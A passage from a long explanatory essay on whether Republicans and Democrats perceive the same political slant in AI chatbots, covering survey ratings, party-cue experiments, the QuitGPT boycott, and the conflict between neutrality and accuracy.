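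|---|---|---|
| Favors Democrats, and is the more slanted of the two | 20 | −20 |
| Favors Democrats, and the other answer is slanted too | 5 | −5 |
| Favors Republicans | 8 | +8 |
| Not slanted, or less slanted than the other | 67 | 0 |

The total is −17, and dividing by 100 gives −0.17. Fox Business reports that score for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers' calculation may be more complicated, but if their scale is similar, a model can get o3's score even when two-thirds of respondents don't single out its answer as slanted. o3's slant seems to have been widespread rather than extreme, since respondents saw it on 27 of the 30 topics and saw none on the other three.

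Comparing two answers is easier than rating one on its own, but it makes each score depend partly on the other answer. A mildly liberal answer may seem fair beside a strongly liberal one. If nearly every model leans left, the scores may understate the slant of the mildly liberal ones.

### What each party saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Harrison. Republicans perceived more slant, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, compared with seven for Democrats. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's models had the second-largest among respondents of both parties.

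People perceived only a small slant in Google's models, which were the closest to neutral. On average, Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. That is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing slant in seven companies' models and Republicans in all eight, though the two findings may come from different statistical tests.

Many Democrats here said that an answer favored their own side, unlike the partisans in the 1985 Stanford study. Hostile media perception may help explain why Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but not why Democrats saw any slant toward their own side.

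The answers about the death penalty suggest what respondents were reacting to. Alibaba's Qwen argued for abolition, saying that execution gives people no second chance and that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. Google's Gemini presented strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and respondents considered its answer neutral. They considered the answer from Amazon's Nova fairly right-slanted, so they weren't calling every chatbot answer liberal.

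Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to the Gallup polls that Schaul cites. An answer against it may therefore stand out more than an equally one-sided answer in favor. Judging by Nova's score, respondents seem to have been able to notice both kinds, but three answers are too few to tell whether respondents judged both equally strictly.

The researchers repeated the ratings in late summer 2025 with the major models then available. Every model except Gemini was rated noticeably left-leaning, and Grok had moved from second place to first. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans saw more left slant in each model than Democrats and independents did, and that Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five.

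Respondents as a whole apparently saw left slant in four of the five models, but Democrats, on average, didn't see it in at least one of those four. A developer that relied on the combined score would correct that model for a slant Democrats didn't see.

### Telling the models to be neutral

The researchers also tried changing the answers. They added an instruction to take a neutral stance and had respondents judge the results.

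The new answers expressed more ambivalence, using words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" and phrases like "careful consideration" more often. Respondents saw less slant in them, and the Polarization Research Lab says this was especially true of Republicans. Harrison adds that people found the neutral answers better in quality and were more likely to trust them.

The effect on people's willingness to use the models is less clear. According to one version of the paper's abstract, interest in using them rose on average. Another version mentions only Republicans, whose interest rose modestly, so any gain among Democrats was probably small.

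A company that wants customers from both parties would still find this useful, since the instruction won over some Republicans and the researchers don't report that it put Democrats off. But it doesn't show that both parties demand neutrality, since many Democrats may have been content with the original answers and nearly as content with the new ones.

It is also unclear whether respondents liked the added arguments or the cautious tone. For example, one editor could revise Qwen's answer on the death penalty by adding a sentence about deterrence and another about victims' families. A second editor could add only that the issue is complex and deserves careful consideration, then reach the same conclusion. Respondents might see less slant in both versions, but only the first contains anything that a supporter of the death penalty would recognize as her own view. A developer that trained a chatbot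 to please raters could end up teaching it the second kind of revision.

Tone could also have the opposite effect. Hall suspects that people may perceive bias in a chatbot whose tone suggests it is just telling them the facts. He and his colleagues planned to study this with questions on which the facts are clear.

### When "unslanted" means "I agree"

Respondents also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party.

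We can conclude that the two parties share a standard only if they had the same answers in mind when they said "unslanted". Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each read two answers about gun control and rate their quality from 1 to 5.

| | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Unslanted, quality 5 | Slanted left, quality 2 |
| Answer B | Slanted right, quality 2 | Unslanted, quality 5 |

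The Democratic and Republican readers both strongly prefer the answer they call unslanted, but no answer satisfies them both. A chart of their ratings would show that both parties prefer neutrality, but not that they disagree about which answers are neutral. People may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it.

The study contains some evidence against this explanation. If "unslanted" only meant "I agree", Democrats would rarely have said that liberal answers favored Democrats, but they said so about most companies' models. In the neutrality experiment, Democrats who were only rewarding agreement should have disliked answers that gave more room to conservative arguments, but the researchers report no such reaction. Agreement probably influences the ratings but does not determine them.

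A Democrat can also say that an answer leans left without objecting to it, because she may recognize the position as her party's and think it is correct. Grimmer's description of the survey uses the word "biased", which most people would take as a criticism, but some respondents may have meant only that an answer resembled a party's position. A developer could learn from their ratings which way the answer leaned, but not whether they wanted it changed.

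*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) raises the possibility that some respondents aren't sincere. People sometimes give "expressive" answers, using a survey to send a partisan message. Republicans who had heard politicians attack "woke AI" might have exaggerated the slant they saw. This doesn't explain the Democrats' ratings well, though, because a Democrat who wanted to help her side would have denied that the answers favored it.

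### Agreement on direction, disagreement on degree

Democrats and Republicans can agree that a model slants left and still disagree about how far to correct it. Suppose Republicans score a model at −0.30 and Democrats score it at −0.08, where negative scores mean a slant toward Democrats and zero means no slant. If the developer moves the answers to the right until Democrats see no slant, Republicans still score the model at −0.22. If the developer keeps going until Republicans see no slant, Democrats score it at +0.22, a slant toward Republicans. As long as the gap between the parties stays the same size, no version of the answers will look neutral to both.

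But if the neutrality instruction reduced perceived slant mostly among Republicans, who had seen more of it, it must have brought the two parties' ratings closer together. That convergence is better evidence of a shared standard than both parties' having seen left slant in the first place. It also fits answers that added arguments rather than replacing one side's with the other's. A Republican who thought the argument about deterrence was missing will notice when the chatbot includes it, while a Democrat will still find every argument that was there before.

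How far this can go is uncertain. Even Google's models, with the smallest slant overall, looked somewhat left-leaning to Republicans.

An average over 30 topics can also look neutral when the individual topics don't. Respondents saw Gemini 2.5 Pro as favoring Democrats on six topics and Republicans on three, with no slant on the other 21. If the six had each scored −0.14, the three +0.08 and the rest zero, the average would be −0.02, the figure Fox Business reports. Opposite slants offset each other in the average, but not for a gun owner who gets a liberal answer about guns and a slightly conservative one about tariffs.

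An average can also hide disagreement between the parties. If half the respondents say that an answer favors Democrats and the other half say that it favors Republicans, its score is zero, the same as if nobody had seen any slant. On 18 of the 30 questions, the parties agreed about nearly all the models. On the other 12, they may have agreed that many answers were fair, or they may have disagreed. Some disagreement is likely, since the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research center, reports that Westwood has presented evidence that perceived slant varies with both the reader's ideology and the topic.

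The researchers released their data, so others can look for these splits. But the 180,126 assessments average only about 250 for each of the 720 combinations of model and question, with perhaps 100 from each party. If ratings were distributed as in the example above, one party's score would have a margin of error of about 0.1, more than half of o3's score. Combining all the models on each topic would give much more precise results.

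A developer looking for a shared standard could therefore use a stricter test than the overall average, counting its answers on a topic as neutral only if Republicans and Democrats, scored separately, both rate them near zero. That way, many satisfied readers in one party couldn't hide many dissatisfied readers in the other. Some topics might never pass, but the developer would know which ones.

### The questions and the hidden instructions

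Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions about values. They argue that readers were unlikely to be mistaking accurate information for partisanship, because facts can't resolve the trade-offs in these questions and because Republicans, Democrats and independents all saw slant across many topics. That argument is reasonable, but it is risky to extend the findings to factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe or who won an election, where one party's voters may reject the evidence. The researchers describe perceived slant as only one of several criteria that companies and policymakers may want to use, and Hall says that neutrality is "not a panacea".

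Schaul's 2026 test reused the study's questions but wasn't a replication, because no panel of Republicans and Democrats rated the answers. No one appears to have published comparable ratings from the public for the models released in 2026.

Schaul's test prompted a critique that also applies to the original study. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that some questions are about positions most Republicans don't hold, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Other questions are loaded. One asks whether the government should decide what colleges teach or "academic freedom" should prevail, which implies that conservatives oppose academic freedom.

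The essay kept only the questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. The number of remaining responses implies that 19 of the 30 questions met this standard.

This criticism weakens Schaul's test more than the public ratings. His reporter had to classify an argument against conquest as left-leaning, whereas a Republican respondent who opposed conquest could call the same answer unslanted. Still, Republicans and Democrats should find it easy to agree about an answer when they already agree about the issue, so the 19 more divisive questions would be a better test of whether they judge slant by the same standard.

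The critique of the instructions is more serious. The academic researchers used Schaul's system prompt, including its reference to an essay, but asked for longer answers. When the LessWrong writer removed Schaul's 30-word limit but kept the other instructions, 62 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Without any system prompt, the share fell to 34 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent.

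The writer suspects that the word "essay" made the models more likely to argue for one side, although the differences in that part of the experiment were within the margin of error. The experiment also used newer models than those the public rated, and other AI models did most of the scoring. But if the 2025 models reacted similarly, respondents were judging more one-sided answers than ChatGPT's users would have seen.

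After OpenAI told Fox Business that it instructs ChatGPT to be objective and lets people customize it, the three researchers replied that they were measuring how users perceive the models' default slant "in practice", not the companies' motives. The phrase "in practice" is too strong because of the system prompt. The prompt doesn't affect their finding that Republicans and Democrats often saw the same slant in the same text, because readers from both parties judged answers produced under the same instructions.

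GPT-5.5 still leaned left when it had no system prompt and was asked only the more divisive questions. It included arguments from both sides in 81 percent of its answers, but by a stricter count, 73 percent showed at least a slight preference for the left. Readers could reasonably call an answer that does both balanced, because it includes each side's arguments, or slanted, because it favors one side.

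### Using the public as a regular judge

Hall hopes companies will collect ratings like these and adjust their models as political norms change. He concedes surveys on this scale are too expensive to run regularly. A company could instead survey small groups and train an AI model to predict how people would rate new answers, but he says current models can't do that accurately.

Developers already collect simpler feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The researchers told Fox Business that this is too crude, since a click doesn't show whether the person was reacting to slant or to something else. A user who dislikes an answer about abortion may have found it biased, badly written or too long.

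Grimmer thinks it is much too early to turn any of this into regulation, so for now companies could ignore the ratings. Even a company that followed them would keep a good deal of power. Hall recommends that each developer decide which of its values are non-negotiable and which it is willing to be neutral about, and the developer would then choose which questions the public judges. If it declared transgender rights non-negotiable and sent only tax policy to the panel, conservatives would have the same complaint as before.

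The public's idea of the middle also changes. Westwood has called political neutrality in technology "a moving target", and *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* uses tariffs as an example. Before Trump, most Republicans cited the evidence that tariffs do harm, and an answer that repeated it would have sounded conservative or like plain economics. Republicans today might well rate the same answer as left-leaning. A developer that followed the ratings would add arguments for tariffs. Republicans could see that as a fair account of a live debate, while Democrats could object that the middle had moved because one party changed its mind.

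## Whether party cues decide the judgment

Republicans and Democrats often saw slant in the same direction when they rated chatbot answers without knowing who made the chatbot. Outside a survey, people usually know. Someone who opens ChatGPT may have heard that OpenAI is "woke", or that its president gave millions of dollars to support Trump. If party cues like these matter more than the text, a chatbot could seem unbiased to both parties in a blind test and still look biased to many of its users.

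### Why party is an easy shortcut

Judging a chatbot's slant from its answers is hard because a user sees only her own conversations and can't easily tell how the chatbot would have answered someone from the other party. But she can learn which politicians its owner supports from a single headline. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite decades of research in which people discounted messages from sources they believed opposed them politically.

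Activists supply plenty of party cues. David Bozell, president of the Media Research Center, told Fox News in 2026 that "we are watching the next phase of media bias unfold in real time". According to the article, three major chatbots largely ignored a controversy over crude remarks by Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, when asked for the latest news about him. A conservative who already distrusts the press could accept Bozell's comparison and come to distrust chatbots without reading any of their answers.

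People have also changed their minds about other institutions when power changed hands. After Trump returned to office, Democrats lost trust in federal agencies' information while Republicans gained some. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal in doubts about whether the government can regulate AI effectively. Democrats may have had good reasons to change their minds, but we would also expect a reversal if many people judge a regulator by who is in charge. They might judge a chatbot by its owner in the same way.

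### ChatGPT with a warning attached

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether a party cue changes how people respond to a chatbot. They first asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, including that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. They chose the claims so that no single party would favor all six. Of the 2,414 people in the initial sample, 93 percent believed at least one.

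Each of the 2,144 respondents in the final sample talked with ChatGPT about one claim they believed. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4.1 and replied three times. The researchers told it to persuade the respondent of the economists' view, using whatever arguments, tone and style would be most persuasive, but not to invent evidence. Respondents rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

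Before the conversation started, the researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four groups:

| Group | What respondents read first | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about bias | −1.20 |
| General caution | AI can't be perfectly neutral, though companies try to reduce bias | About the same as control |
| Light party warning | ChatGPT's training data may tilt it toward the other party's views | −0.93 |
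| Strong party warning | A similar warning, plus Sam Altman's ties to the other party | −0.86 |

The strong warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 40 percent), and the light warning reduced it by 23 percent. In the control group, 34.4 percent of respondents gave up the claim entirely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who read the strong warning.

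The strong warning gave respondents of both parties only true information about Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and they saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized their party, and they saw a photo of him speaking at the White House with Trump. A critic from either party could therefore use true facts to make ChatGPT look hostile.

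Altman's politics may not have mattered much, though. The light warning didn't mention him and worked nearly as well, and the difference between −0.93 and −0.86 is small enough to be chance. Most of the effect seems to have come from the claim about training data.

Respondents who read the strong warning wrote more to ChatGPT than the control group did, and argued with it more. To measure the arguing, the researchers had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the human pushed back harder. The comparisons showed little sign that warned respondents were more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning led people to defend their side against an opponent. That explanation fits the extra arguing better than a loss of interest does.

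The strong warning also made people rate ChatGPT as less persuasive and made them less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions. It slightly reduced their trust in chatbots generally.

Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly to the warnings. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). In the control group, which saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both party warnings raised that suspicion in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Republicans had already heard more about "woke AI", so Democrats might become equally suspicious if their own leaders talked about chatbots in the same way.

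### Resisting an argument and calling it unfair

The experiment measured whether ChatGPT's answers persuaded respondents. They didn't say whether the answers were fair or what rule ChatGPT should have followed. A Republican could think that ChatGPT had explained the case against a trade barrier fairly and still not change her mind. A Democrat who changed his mind about rent control could still think that ChatGPT had left out the best arguments for it.

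The question about ChatGPT's political bias comes closer to measuring perceived slant, but the researchers used it mainly to check that people had taken in the warnings. Respondents who had just read that ChatGPT leaned toward the other party may only have been repeating the warning. ChatGPT had also just argued against one of their beliefs in three replies, under instructions to persuade them, so they had reason to call it one-sided.

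It isn't clear that party loyalty caused the resistance either, because no group read that ChatGPT was biased toward the respondent's own party. A Republican who reads that ChatGPT's training data lean left before discussing tax cuts with it might become more skeptical because she wants her side to win, or because she is wary of any adviser said to be biased. If Republicans who read that ChatGPT leaned right became equally skeptical, ordinary wariness would be the better explanation. The general caution doesn't settle this, since it included reassurance that companies were working on the problem.

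Some results count against party loyalty as the only explanation. The warnings did not affect strong partisans significantly more than weak ones, or people who particularly distrusted the other party significantly more than others. They also worked whether or not the respondent's party tends to favor the economic claim. These comparisons use smaller groups, so they could have missed modest differences.

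ChatGPT also kept most of its influence despite the warnings. People who had just read that ChatGPT and its founder favored the other party still moved 0.86 points toward the economists' view, about 72 percent as far as people who had read no warning. A party cue can therefore make people noticeably more resistant without deciding what they believe. However, the cue was a single short message, and the conversation lasted three rounds. A voter who hears the same accusation every week might react more strongly, or might stop noticing it.

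### Fact-checks from the other side

People in both parties still listened to chatbots that were built to lean left or right. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a left-leaning or right-leaning persona and let it search only news sites with the same leaning.

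In the first experiment, 412 participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them true. They then checked four headlines with one chatbot and the other four with a second, and rated each headline again. The researchers listed the outlets each chatbot would use without calling either chatbot liberal or conservative. One list included *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other included Breitbart and Fox News. Blue and red badges in the answers showed each source's political leaning.

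He and colleagues found that the fact-checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered only for true headlines that were far from the participant's views. For example, a Democrat's trust in a true headline favorable to Republicans would rise less if a conservative chatbot confirmed it than if a more moderate one did.

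Participants also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong or reached no conclusion, so willingness to listen to the other side's chatbot is not always good.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, people formed opinions and made political decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or unmodified chatbot. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the views of whichever biased chatbot they used, according to the University of Washington, whose researchers ran the experiment.

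Some conservatives have complained about this lack of resistance. MRC Free Speech America (2026) worried that people don't recognize the slant in chatbots' answers, and cited October 2025 interviews in which people generally trusted chatbots but distrusted the news media. The claim that the slant is severe is the group's own, but its frustration suggests that years of warnings about liberal technology companies hadn't turned most users against chatbots.

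These findings differ less from DiGiuseppe and Robison's than they first appear to, because chatbots remained persuasive in all of the studies. The differences may come from the cue, since a list of news outlets lets people infer which way a chatbot leans, whereas the warnings told people that ChatGPT might be biased against their side. The task could matter too. People may accept an opponent's correction about whether something happened but not about whether the death penalty is just, and public panels have mostly rated slant on questions of the second kind.

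### OpenAI's standing with each party

Republicans thought better of most AI companies than Democrats did in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of highly visible companies. We would expect the opposite if Republicans simply followed their leaders' complaints about "woke AI". Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Meta, Nvidia, TikTok and X.

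Party cues may explain this, though simple conservative hostility does not. By 2026 Democrats had seen technology executives court Trump, and Republicans had seen him embrace the industry. John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, said people had for a decade seen big technology companies as more progressive, but that the AI companies had now "all shifted to the right", except Anthropic.

ChatGPT's answers probably didn't cause the change. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots' 2025 answers to political quizzes with a 2024 analysis and found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative. Quizzes are a crude test because they make a chatbot choose from a list of answers it might never give otherwise. Still, if ChatGPT's politics stayed roughly the same while the two parties' views of OpenAI diverged, people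 were reacting to something other than slant.

Democrats may have been reacting to concerns about work. In the same poll, 40 percent of Democrats expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. Gen Z, the youngest adults in the poll, were the most likely to expect such harm, at 42 percent, and younger voters lean left. But fears about jobs should hurt every chatbot company, and Anthropic had a partisan gap of only 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

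Ratings of Anthropic also count against the idea that voters take their opinions from party leaders. Republicans and Democrats rated the company almost the same, despite Trump's public break with it over military uses of Claude. Some Republicans may not have heard about the dispute, or may have agreed with Anthropic about mass surveillance.

A company's reputation is different from its chatbot's perceived slant. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, yet within months Republicans in the Harris poll rated OpenAI higher than Democrats did. The two surveys asked different people, but the opinions are compatible, because a Republican can admire OpenAI as a successful American company that works with the president and still think its chatbot is liberal.

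### QuitGPT

Within weeks of Katie Miller's attack on OpenAI from the right, activists on the left were urging people to cancel ChatGPT because of the company's ties to Trump.

TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces the campaign to a loose coalition of activists and digital organizers. They had learned from public records that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. The campaign spread on Reddit and Instagram in early February, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*.

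Its supporters also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT, Futurism reported. The conservative site Townhall reported that the actor Mark Ruffalo shared the campaign's materials and warned that "their tech powers ICE".

Nobody knows how many people left. TechRadar reported the organizers' claim of more than 17,000 pledges from people who had canceled or planned to, but cautioned that the numbers were hard to verify. Futurism reported a claim of more than 700,000 supporters. Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026), updated in November, still gave 700,000 as the campaign's count of pledges. Someone who shares a post or signs a pledge hasn't necessarily canceled a subscription.

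The QuitGPT campaign's stated reasons were mostly political money and immigration enforcement, not slanted answers. A copy of its website says the campaign wants chief executives to "think twice before they get in bed with Trump". The site also describes ChatGPT's users as mostly young and progressive, which gives a boycott from the left a better chance of hurting OpenAI.

So a supporter could believe that ChatGPT answers political questions fairly, or even that it leans left, and still refuse to pay for it. Such a refusal is a judgment about whom to give money to. It shows that politics can affect whether people use a chatbot, but it's weak evidence that politics affects how they interpret its answers.

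The Brockmans' donation shows how one fact can serve as opposite cues. OpenAI's head of marketing mentioned it to show that the company wasn't "woke", and QuitGPT used it as a reason to boycott the company. Everything PR News points out that the money was the couple's own and that OpenAI itself hasn't donated to such committees. A company that advertises its political ties to reassure one party may alarm the other.

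### The polls that are missing

No pollster appears to have published a national poll that asks whether chatbots lean left, lean right or do neither and reports the answers of Republicans and Democrats separately. DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group answered a similar question about ChatGPT, but only after ChatGPT had argued with them.

Pollsters have asked instead about use, comfort and accuracy. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a Change Research survey of 1,892 registered voters in May 2026. The survey compared AI tools with the candidates themselves as sources of information about candidates, and 14 percent of voters considered the AI tools more accurate, 36 percent the candidates, and 36 percent neither.

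Party made only a modest difference in whether people planned to use chatbots to learn about candidates. In the same survey, 60 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans, and 68 percent of independents said they were very unlikely to do so. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found a similar pattern in how comfortable people were with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

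Attitudes toward the people who build AI also seem less partisan than one might expect. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, including how unbiased each group seemed to the public. AI scientists had the worst overall ratings, but opinions about them were the least politicized.

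None of these surveys can replace a poll about slant, since a Democrat might avoid chatbots because they make mistakes, and a Republican might use one every day while discounting its politics. Still, the surveys suggest that chatbots aren't yet as partisan a subject as climate science, so party leaders may be able to change opinions about them more easily.

### One answer under two names

A poll can't separate the effect of a company's name from the effect of its chatbot's answers. To do that, researchers would have to show people the same answer under different names. No published experiment appears to have changed only the party or company label on a chatbot answer and then asked Republicans and Democrats how slanted it was.

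Labels do affect how people judge a text in other ways. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) told participants that online comments came from a human, an AI or some combination of the two. They trusted comments labeled human more than those labeled AI, and familiarity with AI didn't seem to protect them from the labels' influence. The labels had nothing to do with party, so the result shows only that readers take the supposed source into account.

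The closest experiment with party labels is about how people feel toward the parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a Democrat or a Republican and, separately, to agree or disagree with the participant.

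People's reactions depended on what the chatbot argued as well as on its party label. Participants who talked with an agreeable chatbot from the other party ended up with a smaller gap in warmth between the two parties than those who talked with an agreeable chatbot from their own. The difference was about 11 percent of the average gap before the conversations. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them also narrowed the gap, but by less.

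Kim and colleagues found that most of these effects had disappeared a month later. The experiment can't show whether a Republican label makes the same sentence look more conservative, because the chatbot wrote different text in each condition and the researchers weren't studying slant.

Researchers in China have used a design closer to what's needed. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, tests whether hostile media perception extends to chatbots that correct false claims about climate change with a geopolitical angle. It compares corrections from a foreign and a domestic AI, each with or without evidence, and includes a control group. Nationality isn't the same as party, and China has no party competition like America's, so the study is more useful as a model for American researchers than as evidence about American voters.

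Grok would suit an American version because its answers can lean differently from its owner's politics. Blind raters in late summer 2025 considered it the most left-slanted of the major models, though that may have changed. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that Grok was the only model tested whose default answers didn't, on average, get more approval from liberals than from conservatives, although it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

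Suppose researchers took one of Grok's answers about tariffs and told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it. They could score perceived slant from −1 (everyone sees a slant toward Democrats) to +1 (everyone sees a slant toward Republicans). The results might look like this:

| | Labeled ChatGPT | Labeled Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Republicans | −0.20 | −0.05 |

In this invented example, changing the name of the chatbot credited with the answer moves Democrats' average rating by 0.20 and Republicans' by 0.15, although the answer is the same. Democrats would consider it almost neutral from ChatGPT but favorable to Republicans from Grok. xAI could rewrite the answer to suit Democrats who know it came from Grok, but blind raters might then find that it leaned left. A panel that judges anonymous answers can tell a developer how the text reads, but not how much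 of the remaining distrust is about the company.

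## Whether an answer can be neutral and accurate at once

An answer that both Republicans and Democrats approve of could still be wrong. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that people may see a false answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. A developer that trained its chatbot to satisfy both parties might therefore make it less accurate.

### Gemini on Musk and Hitler

On February 25, 2024, the election forecaster Nate Silver posted Gemini's answer to the question of who had harmed society more, Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. According to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, Gemini wrote that critics had called Musk's tweets insensitive and harmful, that Hitler's actions had led to millions of deaths, and that it was "up to each individual to decide". Business Today (2024) quotes a similar answer that included the statement that there was "no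 right or wrong answer".

Silver wrote in a post that Stratechery reprinted that he had reproduced the answer. The next day the *Wall Street Journal* tried the paid version of Gemini and couldn't reproduce the exchanges about Hitler and Stalin, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. Google may already have changed the answers, or the paid version may have behaved differently.

Gemini's answer was factually correct, but it failed because it stated the fact that settles the question and then treated the question as open. The comparison does require the value judgment that killing millions of people is worse than posting insensitive jokes, but almost nobody in either party disputes that. A question can therefore involve values without calling for a balanced answer.

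In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall uses the answer to warn against neutrality at all costs. But the answer is a poor example of what could go wrong with a shared standard, because Republicans and Democrats would both have rejected it. Questions on which many people in one party reject the evidence are a harder test of such a standard.

Gemini may also have treated the two parties' public figures unequally. One user complained that it had called a comparison of Hitler with Obama "inappropriate" but one with Musk "complex". Refusing both comparisons would have made the treatment equal without making Gemini more accurate.

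### Settled, value and mixed questions

The evidence has established that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. Neutrality on this question means giving Republicans and Democrats that same answer. A chatbot can describe the doubters' arguments to someone who asks for them, but giving each side equal weight would be false balance. The chatbot can also acknowledge uncertainty about open questions, such as how fast the planet will warm.

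The death penalty is mostly a question of values. A neutral answer gives the best case for retribution and the best case for mercy without choosing between them. Treating the two equally isn't false balance, because no evidence can show that mercy matters more than retribution. But an answer can still create false balance on supporting claims, such as whether executions deter murder or save money, if it gives a weak claim the same standing as a well-supported one.

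People sometimes complain of false balance when their objection is moral. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, one participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "there are not two sides of this coin". The participant cited no evidence and simply thought the other side was wrong.

The debate over rent control involves both facts and values. Most academic economists reject the claim that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, but a voter could agree with them and still support it to protect current tenants from sudden rent increases. A neutral answer would report the economists' view of supply and then present both sides of the policy debate. It would not create false balance by describing economists as evenly split, or treat their view of supply as proof that rent control is wrong.

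### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

The two Unbiased AI Principles require a model to be truthful and nonpartisan. On some questions, an official could cite one principle to object to an answer that the other seems to require.

If a federal employee asks a chatbot whether tax cuts pay for themselves, truth-seeking favors a plain no, because most academic economists think they don't. A Republican who believes they do might call this a partisan judgment built in by the developer. The chatbot could avoid this complaint by answering that experts are divided, but that would misreport what economists think. A Democrat could object in the same way to a plain answer about rent control and housing supply.

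Defenders of the principles can reply that a true statement isn't a partisan judgment, so no conflict exists. This reply is logically sound, but it helps only people who already agree on what is true. OMB's memo has no rule for which principle takes priority when they conflict.

Developers may face a similar conflict in training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* found that even reward models trained only to prefer true statements usually favored left-leaning statements, and that among existing open-source reward models, the larger ones leaned further left. The lean may come from the topics and wording of the training data, which a developer could change. But if it comes from a real overlap between the facts in the data and liberal positions, removing it could make the model less accurate.

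### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral. They define neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others.

Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so even a neutral speaker takes a position. This is true, but Republicans and Democrats can both hold those values. A shared standard has to be neutral between the two parties, but it can still favor tolerance over intolerance. Fisher and colleagues concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept these values.

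Another premise is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. This is a good argument against treating a compromise as neutral, since a chatbot that recommended one on abortion would be taking a side against everyone who rejects it. But neutrality doesn't need a midpoint under the definition given by Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia. He defines neutral writing as taking no position at all, "left, right, or middle", and presenting each main view through its most convincing arguments.

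Someone still has to decide which views are the main ones. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests counting how many people hold each view. If a chatbot has room for *k* positions and the population is *n* people, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar views should have its position represented. With room for three positions, a third of the population would be enough. This is a fair way to choose among values, but it would produce false balance on a factual question if a third of the public believed something false.

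Fisher and colleagues also argue that refusing to answer favors the stronger side. A chatbot that won't discuss a minority group's legal rights, for example, may keep members of that group from learning them. Even a purely factual answer can favor existing policy. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies only that the current share is 30 percent, they may take the figure as a recommendation.

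Balance can also favor the status quo, because it gives space to positions that already have supporters. In 1996, majorities of both parties in Congress voted to bar federal recognition of same-sex marriages. A chatbot that balanced the two parties' positions that year would have given little space to the case for same-sex marriage.

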